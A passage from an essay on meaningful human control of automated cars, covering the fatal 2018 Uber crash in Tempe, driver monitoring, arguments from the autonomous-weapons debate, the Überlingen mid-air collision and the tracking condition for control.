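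Uber suppressed braking for one second because it was concerned that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. If avoiding a crash after that second still required braking harder than the system's limit, the system would only slow gradually, and would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe. Uber relied mainly on the operator in an emergency, yet the system did not alert her when the suppression began. Bainbridge had criticised this kind of arrangement, in which a person has to deal with the cases that the designers could not.

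Uber also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its emergency braking prevented the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and that person had to log unusual events on a tablet as well as watch the road.

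Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the system driving. From the video of this trip, NTSB investigators found that she was looking down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its records showed no interaction.

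The board concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond, and could probably have avoided the crash or lessened the impact. It found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

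The operator chose to watch television at work, so the crash is poor evidence that attention fades in people who are trying to concentrate. The board nevertheless called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Uber's records give some support to the board's view. Supervisors seldom checked the in-car video, but between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine.

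In March 2019 a county prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part but recommended further investigation of Vasquez, Fortune (2019) reported. Prosecutors later charged her with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The conviction may become a misdemeanour if she completes her probation. Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. They also argued that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that her only job was to watch the road.

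### Cameras that watch the driver

Uber's camera recorded Vasquez looking away but did not warn her. A driver monitoring system is meant to respond immediately. A small camera, usually infrared so that it works at night, films the driver's face, and software estimates where the driver is looking and whether their eyes are open. If the driver looks away for too long, the car shows a warning. If the driver does not respond, the car typically adds a sound or vibration, and some cars then slow down, stop or refuse to turn the automation on again. Older systems measured only whether the driver's hands were turning the wheel slightly, which a person can do while reading a phone.

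After a fatal 2016 crash in Florida involving a partially automated car, the NTSB asked six manufacturers to develop better ways to sense whether drivers were engaged and alert them if they weren't. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it added a second operator to each car and began monitoring its operators in real time.

European Union rules that took effect in July 2026 require cars to have a camera that watches the driver's face (Popa, 2026, *US may scrap the steering-wheel rule for driverless cars*). Summaries of the technical requirements usually say that the car must warn a driver who looks away for more than 3.5 seconds at 50 kilometres per hour or faster, or for more than 6 seconds between 20 and 50. The rule covers new cars with or without automation. A camera that watches the driver throughout the trip might help someone in Shanahan's position, but one that works only while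 the automation is on would not. The rule requires only a warning, so a car that doesn't slow down when the driver ignores the warning still complies.

A 3.5-second limit is long compared with how fast hazards develop. If the woman on the motorway glances down just as the van comes into view 150 metres ahead, at 120 kilometres per hour she travels 117 metres before the warning sounds. That leaves 33 metres, and she needs about 70 to stop.

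In Tempe, the same limit would have produced a warning about 2.5 seconds before impact. To stop in time, Vasquez would have had to start braking as hard as the car could within about 1.3 seconds of the warning. That is faster than the average takeover in urgent simulator experiments, although braking a little later could still have reduced the impact. Warnings would probably have mattered more earlier in the trip. She had already looked down for 26.5 seconds at a stretch, and warning her each time, or alerting her employer, might have persuaded her to put the phone away.

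Even a perfect camera measures only where the driver's eyes are pointing, and a driver can watch the road without situation awareness. On the test track, the reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 28 per cent still crashed. They saw the object but did not realise in time that the car would not avoid it. Bainbridge had noticed the same problem in plants where managers tried to keep operators attentive by making them write down instrument readings, which people can do without noticing what the numbers are.

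Researchers have tried to measure more than gaze. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) used recordings of 54 drivers from the test-track experiments to develop an algorithm for predicting who would crash, and found that some patterns in their behaviour before the object appeared were associated with crashing. This is promising, but the algorithm would have to work for other drivers and on other roads before anyone could rely on it. *Mind the road* took a more direct approach and recorded drivers' brain activity with a mobile sensor. Such a sensor might detect fading attention in a driver whose eyes are still on the road, but it would not show whether she knows that the car is about to fail.

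### What attentive supervisors can do

The same experiments also provide evidence in favour of supervision. On the test track, the automation would have hit the object every time, but 55 of the 76 drivers prevented the collision. In an earlier incident recorded by Uber, an operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle that had entered the test car's lane, and hit a parked car instead. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car alerted Vasquez that its driving system was disengaging, and she took control within 3 seconds.

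Looking away may also do less harm than it seems. Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues (2016), in *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving*, gave people visual tasks of different lengths, then showed them a road scene and asked them to press a button if they saw a hazard. How long they had looked away made no difference to how often or how quickly they detected imminent hazards. The researchers suggest that a hazard straight ahead captures attention automatically. This is compatible with the test-track results, because those drivers also saw the object. Many of them failed to realise that they had to act, which a button press does not measure.

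Better monitoring could therefore prevent crashes caused by drivers who are not looking, but it would do less for drivers who are looking and expect the car to handle the situation. A driver who has seen her car make mistakes may be quicker to step in. But engineers cannot safely provide that experience by making the car fail more often, and Bainbridge warned that people would then stop trusting the system.

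To find out how much supervisors contribute to safety, researchers would have to count the failures that drivers missed as well as those they caught. Manufacturers could record every override with the sensor data, and simulate what the car would have done if the driver had not acted. The simulations would show that some overrides prevented a crash, others were unnecessary, and a few caused one. To test driver monitoring, a manufacturer could randomly assign different warning systems to cars already on the road and compare crashes and near misses per kilometre over a year or more. A trial of that length would also show whether drivers start to ignore the warnings, which a 30-minute drive cannot. Researchers would also need figures for similar drivers on the same roads without automation, since even a poor supervisor in a good automated car might crash less often than an attentive person driving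 manually.

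## Whether control requires the power to override

Since nobody can intervene in time in some urgent moments, solving the puzzle depends on whether its first premise is true. That premise, the direct-control view, says that the power to override is necessary for control. Anyone who regards a supervised car as under control simply because it has a brake pedal assumes that this power is also sufficient. A person could accept either claim and reject the other, so they need separate tests.

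### Why people want a human to decide each time

The most developed arguments for direct control come from the debate about autonomous weapons. Asaro (2012), a philosopher of technology and co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, argues in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* that nobody may take a human life without "an informed and considered human decision" in each use of force. The international lawyer O'Connell, in *Banning Autonomous Killing*, holds that a human must make the final decision to kill at or very near the time of the lethal impact. She regards the time between the decision and the impact as the critical issue. She thinks most people would agree that no human was meaningfully involved in an attack if a programmer wrote the instructions for it months or years earlier.

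One reason for this view is that designers cannot foresee every situation. Asaro points out that the laws of war require interpretation. For example, whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities depends on that person's intentions and the tactical situation, and the Red Cross offers guidelines for judging this but no formula. Traffic also presents situations that require interpretation, such as when a police officer waves cars through a red light.

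Another reason is respect for the people at risk. Asaro would object to a machine that decides to kill even if it made fewer mistakes than a soldier, because he thinks a person must consider a life before ending it. If a computer can tell civilians from combatants better than people can, he wants it to advise a person who then decides. O'Connell takes the same position about a computer that could replicate the human conscience.

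Direct control also makes it clear whom to blame. A commander can delegate authority to a subordinate, who is then responsible for how he uses it, but the commander must still supervise him. Asaro argues that nobody can delegate authority to a machine in this way, because a machine is not a responsible agent.

The arguments about foresight and blame apply to cars with little change. The argument about respect is weaker for cars, because braking for a van does not involve selecting anybody to kill. Both writers leave room for some protective machines. O'Connell proposes her rule only for offensive force, and Asaro would let negotiators discuss exemptions for missile defences and for reactive armour, which explodes outwards to stop an incoming shell. A human operator would be too slow to fire reactive armour. Emergency braking is more like reactive armour than like a missile that searches for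 targets, so someone who accepts the whole case against autonomous weapons could still accept a car that brakes without the driver's approval.

### Control in traffic law and safety engineering

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which most European countries have joined, comes close to making the direct-control view law. Under Article 8, every moving vehicle must have a driver, who must be able to control it at all times. Article 13 requires drivers to keep their vehicles under control in all circumstances, so that they can exercise proper care and perform any necessary manoeuvre.

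Two amendments have loosened these rules. Since 2016, a system that influences how a vehicle drives has counted as compatible with them if it meets international technical regulations, even if the driver cannot override it. Other such systems count as compatible if the driver can override them or switch them off. Since July 2022, Article 34 bis has allowed an automated driving system to satisfy the requirement for a driver while it is in use, provided that it complies with the technical regulations and with national law on its operation. This applies only in countries whose own law allows such systems.

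The amendments show that governments no longer treat the override as essential. But lawmakers can deem a requirement met even when it is not, so the amendments are not evidence that anybody controls the car.

Safety engineers use a narrower idea of control. ISO 26262, the main international standard for the safety of a car's electrical and electronic systems, defines *controllability* as the ability of the people involved, including pedestrians and other drivers, to avoid harm by reacting in time. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and its controllability. As a guide, a hazard is "simply controllable" if at least 99 per cent of people could avoid the harm, "normally controllable" if at least 90 per cent could, and "difficult to control or uncontrollable" if fewer could.

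The three ratings together determine how strictly engineers must develop the part, on a scale from A to D. If a fault could occur in everyday driving and kill someone, the part needs level B when the fault is simply controllable and level D, the strictest, when it is difficult to control. Engineers may therefore build a car with faults that no driver could correct in time, but they have to make those faults much less likely. They treat a human response as one safeguard among several and compensate when it is weak.

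ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. A car that misreads a stopped van while every part works as designed comes under a companion standard, ISO 21448.

*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) compares American policies on weapons and cars, which differ sharply. The Department of Defense requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", while the Department of Transportation, in its main policy document on automated vehicles, AV 3.0, no longer assumes that a vehicle needs a human driver. Some states still required one. Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish *direct control*, which includes whether an operator can override the machine, from *indirect control*, which is the degree of trust people can have in its performance. Trust can be misplaced, so indirect control needs evidence that the machine is reliable.

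### Overrides that exist only on paper

A driver has a *formal* override if she has a working pedal, wheel or button and permission to use it. She has an *effective* override if using it in her actual situation could bring about a better result. If a car is travelling at 70 miles per hour when an obstacle is first detected 100 metres ahead, the average driver has a formal override but cannot stop in time.

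Asaro essentially accepts this distinction. He says that having a human in the decision process is necessary but not sufficient, because a person who approves targets without time or information "may be no better than an automaton". Horowitz and Scharre give a similar example of a person who presses a button by reflex. Firlej and Taeihagh quote American diplomats as saying that engineers can build human judgement into an automated system.

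For a driver, an effective override requires five things:

- **Information.** She has to perceive the hazard and know what the car is doing about it.
- **Understanding.** She has to realise that the car will not cope. Many of the drivers who hit the object on the test track were looking straight at it but did not grasp this.
- **Time.** She has to be able to finish the manoeuvre, not just begin it.
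- **A better action.** Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, imagines a car waiting at a traffic light with other vehicles on all sides while a distracted lorry driver approaches from behind. The most alert driver in the world could do little there.
- **Motivation.** She has to be willing to overrule a machine that is usually right, knowing that others may blame her if the override causes a crash.

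Designers can supply some of what a driver needs to intervene, such as information through a clear display and time through an earlier warning. But if any one of these needs is not fully met, meeting the others may not help, and the cause is often outside the driver's control. Asaro concludes that it is irresponsible to design a system that makes rushed or uninformed human decisions likely. On that view, a manufacturer that relies on an override drivers cannot use has failed in its duty, even if the manual tells them to intervene.

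The power to override is therefore not sufficient for control, and even a leading defender of direct control agrees.

### The argument for control in advance

It is harder to show that the power to override is not necessary. The main argument runs as follows:

1. A person can control an outcome by choosing the rule that produces it.
2. In the last second or so before a crash, a person driving manually reacts and does not deliberate.
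3. A rule that people make beforehand can reflect more thought than such a reaction.
4. So in those moments people can control a car through a rule at least as well as a manual driver controls it by reacting, even if nobody can override the car.

The first premise fits many ordinary cases. A homeowner who installs a circuit breaker controls whether a faulty kettle starts a fire, even if she is asleep when the breaker trips. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, makes the military version of the argument. He describes how NATO commanders set goals, select targets, compare weapons and plan the mission, checking legal requirements at each stage. Eventually somebody makes a decision after which no human can influence the violent effects. A sniper reaches this "point of no return" when he pulls the trigger, but for a weapon that searches an area for enemy tanks, it comes at launch, perhaps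 long before the weapon fires.

Roorda holds that humans remain in control because a person decides whether to use the weapon. That person must consider the current situation, how the weapon will behave, what may change before it strikes, how good the intelligence is and what the law requires. If doubts remain, the person can cancel the attack or plan further, for example by shortening the mission or choosing a smaller area with fewer civilians. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven contrast this view with Asaro's demand for a human decision near the time of each attack. They agree with Roorda that control does not require a person to be close to the weapon's effect in space or time. But they doubt that existing procedures are enough, because commanders may not understand what a complex weapon can do.

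Someone driving manually can also be too late to intervene. At 120 kilometres per hour on a dry road, a driver less than 70 metres from a stopped van cannot stop before hitting it, however quickly she reacts. Her control over that outcome depended on the speed and following distance she chose earlier. Even manual driving, the standard example of direct control, therefore depends partly on control exercised in advance.

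The first premise is too broad. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. She has to accept being held accountable for the result, but she does not control how the coin lands, even though she chose the rule that produces the result. A rule gives control only if it links circumstances to the responses somebody wanted, and the conditions for this must be explained separately.

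The second premise has good support. Goodall notes that drivers in dangerous situations decide quickly, under great stress and with little forethought. They see only part of the scene and have rarely driven their cars at the limits of handling. The debate over autonomous weapons suggests why people overlook this. ICRC's *Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control* (2018) observes that the demand for human control assumes that people control weapons in current operations. The demand for direct control over cars rests on a similar assumption about drivers, which is doubtful in the last second before a crash.

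A defender of direct control could correctly reply that a driver's reflexes are still her own. An experienced driver who brakes without thinking draws on years of practice, and may react better than a beginner who chooses carefully. But if her reflex counts as control because of that practice, then much of her control comes from what she did beforehand, which supports the opposing view.

The third premise is the most open to dispute. According to Goodall, a major disadvantage of automated cars is that a programmer decides months or years ahead how they will crash, whereas a driver can decide on the spot. O'Connell would presumably agree. But the programmer fixes only how the car responds to what it detects, and the car still detects the van at the time. Unlike the car, a driver can reconsider whether the response makes sense, but one second is too little time to do so.

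Still, the premise is only that a rule *can* reflect more thought, and even a deliberate rule can be bad. Uber's rule suppressing emergency braking for one second, which failed in Tempe, was also made in advance.

The conclusion also leaves open who has control. Engineers wrote the rule for stopped vans and regulators approved the car, while the woman on the motorway only switched the system on. Roorda's commander decides on each mission with fresh intelligence, but the engineers' rule applies to millions of trips they will never hear about. So the argument undermines the claim that *nobody* controls the car in the last second, but it doesn't show that the person inside does.

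### The collision over Überlingen

Aviation has long used rules made in advance for emergencies that leave no time for discussion. Airliners carry collision-avoidance systems that exchange signals with nearby aircraft. If two aircraft are on course to collide, the systems instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, pilots defer to the system by default in split-second emergencies, but may overrule it for good reason, for example when the other pilot is plainly overruling theirs.

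On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were flying at the same altitude on crossing courses near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The air traffic controller in Zurich, working alone at two screens, noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. About seven seconds later, the Tupolev's collision-avoidance system told its crew to climb, and the Boeing's told its crew to descend. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the conflict, and a colleague replied that the controller was sending them down. The controller, who did not know what either system had advised, repeated his instruction to descend.

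Both aircraft descended. They collided about 36 seconds after the systems' first instructions, and all 71 people on board died, many of them schoolchildren.

German investigators concluded that the aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed their systems. The Tupolev's crew replaced their system's advice with a human decision at the last moment, which is what the direct-control view asks people to be able to do, although the system was only advising them and not flying the aircraft. The crew had enough time to act and every reason to avoid a crash, but they did not know that the other aircraft's system was telling its crew to descend. The two systems had that information because they had coordinated their advice.

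The case shows that a human decision close to the event can make a good rule fail, especially one that works only if everybody follows it. The same could happen on a road if several automated cars had coordinated their braking and one driver steered across them. One disaster doesn't show that pilots should never overrule the system, since successful overrides attract far less attention.

The collision also reflected badly on the people who made the rules in advance. Investigators found that the international rules and operating instructions for the systems were incomplete and partly contradictory, so the crew had no clear guidance on whether to obey the controller or the computer. The same problem had arisen in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines jets narrowly avoided a collision after one crew followed a controller's instruction against the advice of its system. After Überlingen, the International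 Civil Aviation Organization made it clear that pilots must follow the system when it conflicts with a controller. Engineers later improved the software so that it would more reliably reverse its advice when one aircraft moves the wrong way.

### An obstacle, a failing sensor and a flooded road

How much an override adds depends on the time available and on what the person knows. Three invented cases differ in both.

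In the first, a car is driving itself through a town at 50 kilometres per hour when a cyclist falls into its path 14 metres ahead, about one second away. With the same deceleration as in the motorway example, the car needs 12 metres to stop, so its system must begin braking within about 0.14 seconds to avoid the cyclist. A supervising driver with a takeover time of 1.14 seconds, the average that one review found for 3-second time budgets, would hit the cyclist before touching the brake.

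The override has no practical value in that second, and it could do harm if the driver seized the wheel and cancelled the braking. The direct-control view implies that a car is under control if it leaves the braking to her, because she has a pedal, but under nobody's control if it brakes perfectly by itself, which is hard to accept. But a good manual driver might have seen the cyclist wobble and slowed down earlier, so rules made in advance also have to cover the seconds before an emergency.

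In the second case, salt spray coats the cameras of a conditionally automated car over ten minutes on a motorway. This driver has plenty of time to take over, since the slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment took 25.7 seconds to resume control. The driver in this case also has a better option, because she can see through a clean windscreen and drive the car herself.

The override is useful here. The car could stop on its own, but stopping beside a motorway is risky and would leave the driver stranded when she could have driven home. A slow decline gives her no sudden event to notice, so the override is effective only if the car measures the decline and tells her about it. Firlej and Taeihagh describe a comparable rule in the American directive on autonomous weapons, under which a weapon that cannot complete an attack in line with its operator's intentions should ask for human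 input or end the attack.

In the third case, a passenger in a driverless car sees brown water across the road 200 metres ahead. The car is travelling at 50 kilometres per hour and does not slow down, perhaps because its sensors register the water as a flat surface. She has more than 13 seconds before the car must begin braking. A neighbour told her that morning that the stream had washed away part of the road, and the car does not have this information.

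An override could save her life. She needs only a way to make the car stop, not a steering wheel or a driving licence. The designer might still let the car choose where to stop, so that a frightened passenger cannot halt it on a level crossing. This resembles the delayed override that SAE International allows at Level 4, and it seems reasonable as long as the car stops before the water. The override would not help if she were asleep or the car were empty, and the outcome would then depend on whether engineers had prepared the car for floods.

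She has the information, understanding and time to intervene, a better action available and a strong motive to take it, so denying her a stop button would waste the best safeguard available. A supporter of control in advance who saw no need for the button would be making the opposite mistake to the one in the first case.

### When nobody foresaw the situation

Rules made in advance can fail in situations their makers never imagined but that a person on the spot might recognise at once. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) raise a version of this objection against the view that commanders exercise enough control over a weapon when they plan an attack. They call that view too permissive because planning helps little when a weapon pursues targets that appear after launch, and they find it especially troubling when civilians are nearby. They also reject the opposite extreme, a single strict protocol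 for every weapon and use.

Goodall shows how quickly a list of rules for cars would run into problems. A rule never to injure a person, read literally, would forbid hard braking, which can cause whiplash. Engineers could add an exception, but freak accidents and new road layouts would keep requiring more.

Part of the answer is that a rule need not list situations. It can tell the car how to compare outcomes, whatever the situation is. Goodall gives a simple formula for the expected harm of a path *X*:

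*f(X) = sum over all outcomes x of s(x) × P(x | X)*

Here *s(x)* is the severity of an outcome and *P(x | X)* is its probability if the car takes that path. The car chooses the path with the lowest total. Goodall gives the example of a bus that swerves into the car's lane on a narrow bridge. The car can leave the bridge, hit the bus head-on, or try to squeeze past, which works only if the bus returns to its lane. The table uses invented severities of 90 for leaving the bridge, 40 for the head-on crash, 70 for a failed attempt to squeeze past and 0 for a successful one.

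| Path | Expected harm if the bus has a 10% chance of returning | Expected harm if the chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the bridge | 90 | 90 |
| Hit the bus head-on | 40 | 40 |
| Squeeze past | 63 | 35 |

The car would crash head-on in the first situation and squeeze past in the second. Its programmers would not need to have thought about buses on bridges, but they would have to decide how to compare a death with an injury, which Goodall regards as the hardest moral part of the problem. The method also works only if the car recognises what is in front of it, so it would not help if the car mistook a lorry for the sky.

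Limits on where the car may drive are another part of the answer. Roorda argues that planners can deal with uncertainty about a weapon by restricting its area, its targets and the length of its mission. A car's operational design domain does the same. Paradoxically, Roorda notes, commanders may restrict a sophisticated weapon more tightly than a simple one if they understand it less well. The same caution seems right for cars, although it would reduce their benefits. Surprises can also happen within the limits, such as a quiet road collapsing in fair weather.

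The override covers many of the rest, because a person can often notice and respond to an unforeseen situation that develops slowly, such as the flooded road. This is the strongest reason to keep an override even in a car that rarely needs one.

The hardest cases are both unforeseen and fast. If the car misreads the stopped van, it won't apply its rule for stopped vehicles, and a woman reading her phone has about 2.4 seconds to save herself. Control in advance has failed, and her override will probably fail too. The objection is sound for these cases, but it gives no reason to prefer direct control, which does no better.

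Supporters of direct control could respond by proposing lower speeds, so that drivers are less often too slow to intervene. A driver who takes over in 2.25 seconds needs about 144 metres to stop from 120 kilometres per hour, but only about 23 metres from 30. But lower speeds would also help the automation, so a supporter of control in advance could recommend them for the same reason.

A mistaken rule is worse than a mistaken driver in one respect, because every car in the fleet follows it. If the software misjudges floods, the cars may drive into every flooded road they meet until somebody corrects it, whereas a driver who misjudges a flood endangers only the people around her. Engineers can correct every car at once, which nobody can do with drivers, but only if they learn of the first failure quickly and can stop the other cars in the meantime.

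## Control as response to human reasons

A rule made in advance gives control only if it links circumstances to the responses somebody wanted. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to define this link with their *tracking condition*, which requires a system's behaviour to vary with the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts. They based it on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility (1998) and Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge (1981).

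### Guidance control

Philosophers have long disagreed about how much control a person needs over an action to be responsible for it. Some think she must have a special power to escape the influence of her genes, her brain and her circumstances. Anyone who accepts this may easily conclude that people lose control over a decision when they hand it to a computer. Fischer and Ravizza are *compatibilists*, who think people can be responsible for actions with ordinary causes if the right kind of process produced them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven chose a compatibilist theory partly because it leaves open whether people can control what a machine does.

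According to Fischer and Ravizza, a person has *guidance control* over an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is her own. The second requirement gave rise to the tracing condition, which concerns who can answer for a system. A process responds to reasons if it would lead her to recognise strong reasons and act on them in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances. Veluwenkamp (2022) summarises this standard as recognising the relevant reasons in many circumstances and acting on some of them in some circumstances.

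A phobia can block this response. Suppose a man with agoraphobia sees from his window that somebody has collapsed in the street. He could help without serious risk, and he agrees that he should, but his fear keeps him indoors. His own mind produces this behaviour, so in one sense he causes it. But his fear would have kept him inside despite almost any reason to go out. Fischer and Ravizza excuse him on the same grounds as someone whose behaviour is caused by a powerful drug or a brain lesion.

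Their test concerns what the process would do in other circumstances, even if the person could not bring those circumstances about. For example, a learner driver turns right because her route goes right. Her instructor has a second set of controls and would have forced the same turn if she had tried to go left. She could not have made the car go anywhere else, but she still steered it, and for a reason. Without the instructor, she would have turned left if the route had gone left. If this is enough for control, the direct-control view is wrong to require that a person be able to change the outcome at that moment.

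Fischer and Ravizza wrote about a single person's mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend their theory by treating the machine as part of the process through which people act. On this view, control in the case of the woman on the motorway depends on whether the car, software, road and people together would respond to the reasons for braking. Her own ability to brake in time is only one part of that.

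### Two conditionals for a car and a pedestrian

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define what it means to respond by borrowing from Nozick, who wanted to explain why a true belief with good grounds can fall short of knowledge. In their example, a woman is watching a Wimbledon final in which Federer is about to beat Nadal. While she is making coffee, rain stops play and the broadcaster switches to the previous year's final, which Federer also won. She returns, sees Federer serving for the match in the old final, turns off the television and concludes that he is the champion. When play resumes, he wins. Her belief is true and she had good grounds for it, but she would have believed the same thing if he had lost.

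Nozick's solution was to add two conditionals. If the belief were false, she would not hold it, and if it were true, she would. A thermometer meets the same standard, because the mercury would stand higher if the room were warmer and lower if it were colder. For a car approaching a pedestrian, the conditionals become:

1. If a pedestrian were stepping into the car's path, the car would register her and yield.
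2. If nobody were there, the car would not register anyone and would drive on.

A car that violates the first conditional has a *miss*, and one that violates the second has a *false alarm*. Both conditionals combine a fact with a response because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require two kinds of tracking. The system must represent the world correctly and do what the relevant people have reason to want in that situation.

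The Uber car in Tempe failed on both counts, because it recognised too late that Elaine Herzberg would be in its path and then delayed braking. Uber chose the delay to avoid false alarms, but the delay made a miss more likely. Designers face this trade-off between false alarms and misses with any imperfect detector.

No car will satisfy both conditionals every time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept a reasonable threshold of reliability, which depends on the system's purpose, and they do not rule out software that works with probabilities. But a low average failure rate is not enough to establish tracking. Two cars might each fail to yield to one pedestrian in 100,000, one at random and the other whenever the pedestrian is pushing a bicycle. The second car does not track the reason to yield to people pushing bicycles.

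Tracking also depends on what the users know. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a cockpit gauge that always shows 10 per cent too much fuel. A crew who know about the error can correct for it, so the gauge tracks the fuel level for them but not for a new crew who have not heard about the error. Similarly, a car that always brakes late for cyclists might be manageable for an owner who has learned to expect this, but not for someone who rented the car that morning.

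### Right answers from the wrong feature

A system can give right answers for a long time without tracking what its users care about. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with an image classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues described in 2016. The software learned from labelled photographs to tell wolves from huskies, and it sorted new photographs correctly. It did so by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs but not in the husky photographs, so it would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf.

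The classifier satisfied the conditionals only while wolves and snow appeared together. To track wolves, it would have to classify animals correctly against many backgrounds, including huskies in snow and wolves on grass. A car could have the same fault. If its software had learned to expect pedestrians wherever there were crossing markings, it would yield reliably at marked crossings and might pass thousands of trials there, but it would fail to yield to a woman crossing between junctions. Uber's software had a similar limitation with people crossing outside a crosswalk.

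Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that a system without proper tracking is not under meaningful human control, however efficient it is and even if it achieves worthy goals. They compare it to a person acting under a drug, whose mind causes the behaviour without rationally controlling it. This standard is demanding, since a fleet could have fewer crashes than human drivers over several years and still fail to meet it. But the strictness has a practical reason. If a car does well only because two things usually occur together, it will stop doing well when one occurs without the other, and its makers will not know in advance where that will happen.

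### Whose reasons count

Neither conditional requires a person to give orders at the time, so the tracking condition allows people to have control without a say in each decision. The relevant reasons can be those of the driver, but also of designers, programmers, legislators or policy-makers, however many layers of hardware and software separate these people from the result.

Several people have reasons for the car to brake for the van stopped on the motorway. Engineers wanted cars to brake for stationary vehicles, legislators had reason to require it, the van's driver does not want to be hit, and the woman reading her phone wants to reach her sister alive. If the car brakes because the van is there, and would have driven on if the lane had been clear, its behaviour responds to all of these reasons, even though none of these people took part in the decision. The car only has to behave differently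 when the reasons are different. It does not need to understand morality, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out.

They do not count everybody's reasons equally. In their view, an automated car must be able to comply with all traffic rules, and sometimes also with unwritten conventions that protect other road users. It need not follow one driver's personal reading of those rules. If the woman believes that an amber light means "speed up", the car does not have to act on that belief.

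Engineers can also secure tracking by changing the road. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car that cannot interact safely with pedestrians and cyclists might still be under meaningful human control if it drives in a lane separated from them. This is sensible, but tracking then depends partly on the barrier between them. The car is no better at yielding to someone who climbs over, so the arrangement tracks pedestrians only as well as the barrier keeps them out.

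Separate lanes may also be unfair. An expert interviewed for *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) warned that lanes reserved for automated vehicles could marginalise people who cannot afford one.

### Proximal and distal reasons

A single movement of a car usually has several reasons behind it. Veluwenkamp quotes an example from Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio in which a car steers right because the driver wants to leave the motorway. She wants to leave it because she is going home, and she is going home because she wants an early night, which will help her do well at work the next day.

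Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arrange such reasons on a *proximity scale*. Proximal reasons are simple and close in time to the car's movement, while distal reasons are more complex and usually further from it. Unlike Michon's division of the driver's task, the scale also includes a society's norms and its lawmakers.

| Position on the scale | Example | Who typically has the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Proximal | Steer right now | Driver |
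| Intermediate | Get home tonight | Driver or passenger |
| Distal | Keep town streets safe for cyclists | Legislators and the public |

Veluwenkamp notes that the scale has no exact definition. For most purposes only the order matters, and it helps designers find reasons they have overlooked. A car without automation responds almost perfectly to the driver's proximal reasons, since it turns when she turns the wheel. It responds to her plan to get home only through her steering and braking, and it stops responding to that plan if she falls asleep.

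Designers could also use the scale to settle conflicts with a simple rule: follow a proximal reason unless it conflicts with a more distal one. This generally puts laws and safety before the wishes of the person in the car. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer the rule only as an illustration, and designers who cared more about individual freedom could choose a different one.

### A passenger in a hurry to reach the hospital

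Suppose a driverless car is taking a man to a hospital 5 kilometres away, where his father is dying. The speed limit is 50 kilometres per hour. A cyclist ahead is riding at 20 towards a pothole. The man tells the car to pass the cyclist at once and then drive at 70.

| Reason | Whose it is | Position on the scale | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the cyclist now | Passenger | Proximal | Pulling out at once |
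| Reach the hospital quickly | Passenger | Intermediate | The fastest route |
| Steer round the pothole | Cyclist | Proximal | Leaving her extra room |
| Prevent deaths and injuries on town roads | Legislators | Distal | Keeping to 50 and passing only with enough room |

Under the simple rule, the legislators' reason prevails, so the car keeps to the limit and stays behind the cyclist until it can pass her safely. The passenger loses little time. Driving the whole 5 kilometres at 70 km/h instead of 50 would save him about 1 minute and 43 seconds, and following the cyclist for 300 metres delays him by about half a minute.

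The cyclist's risk changes much more. With the same braking as in the motorway example, the car needs 12 metres to stop from 50 kilometres per hour and 24 metres from 70. If she fell 14 metres ahead and the car braked immediately, it would stop in time if it had been travelling at 50, but would hit her at about 45 kilometres per hour if it had been travelling at 70.

A car tracks a reason if the reason affects what the car does in suitable circumstances, so it can track the passenger's hurry even though a stronger reason now outweighs it. If he were not in a hurry, the car might take a quieter route or wait longer before passing. If the limit were 70 and the road were empty, it would drive at 70.

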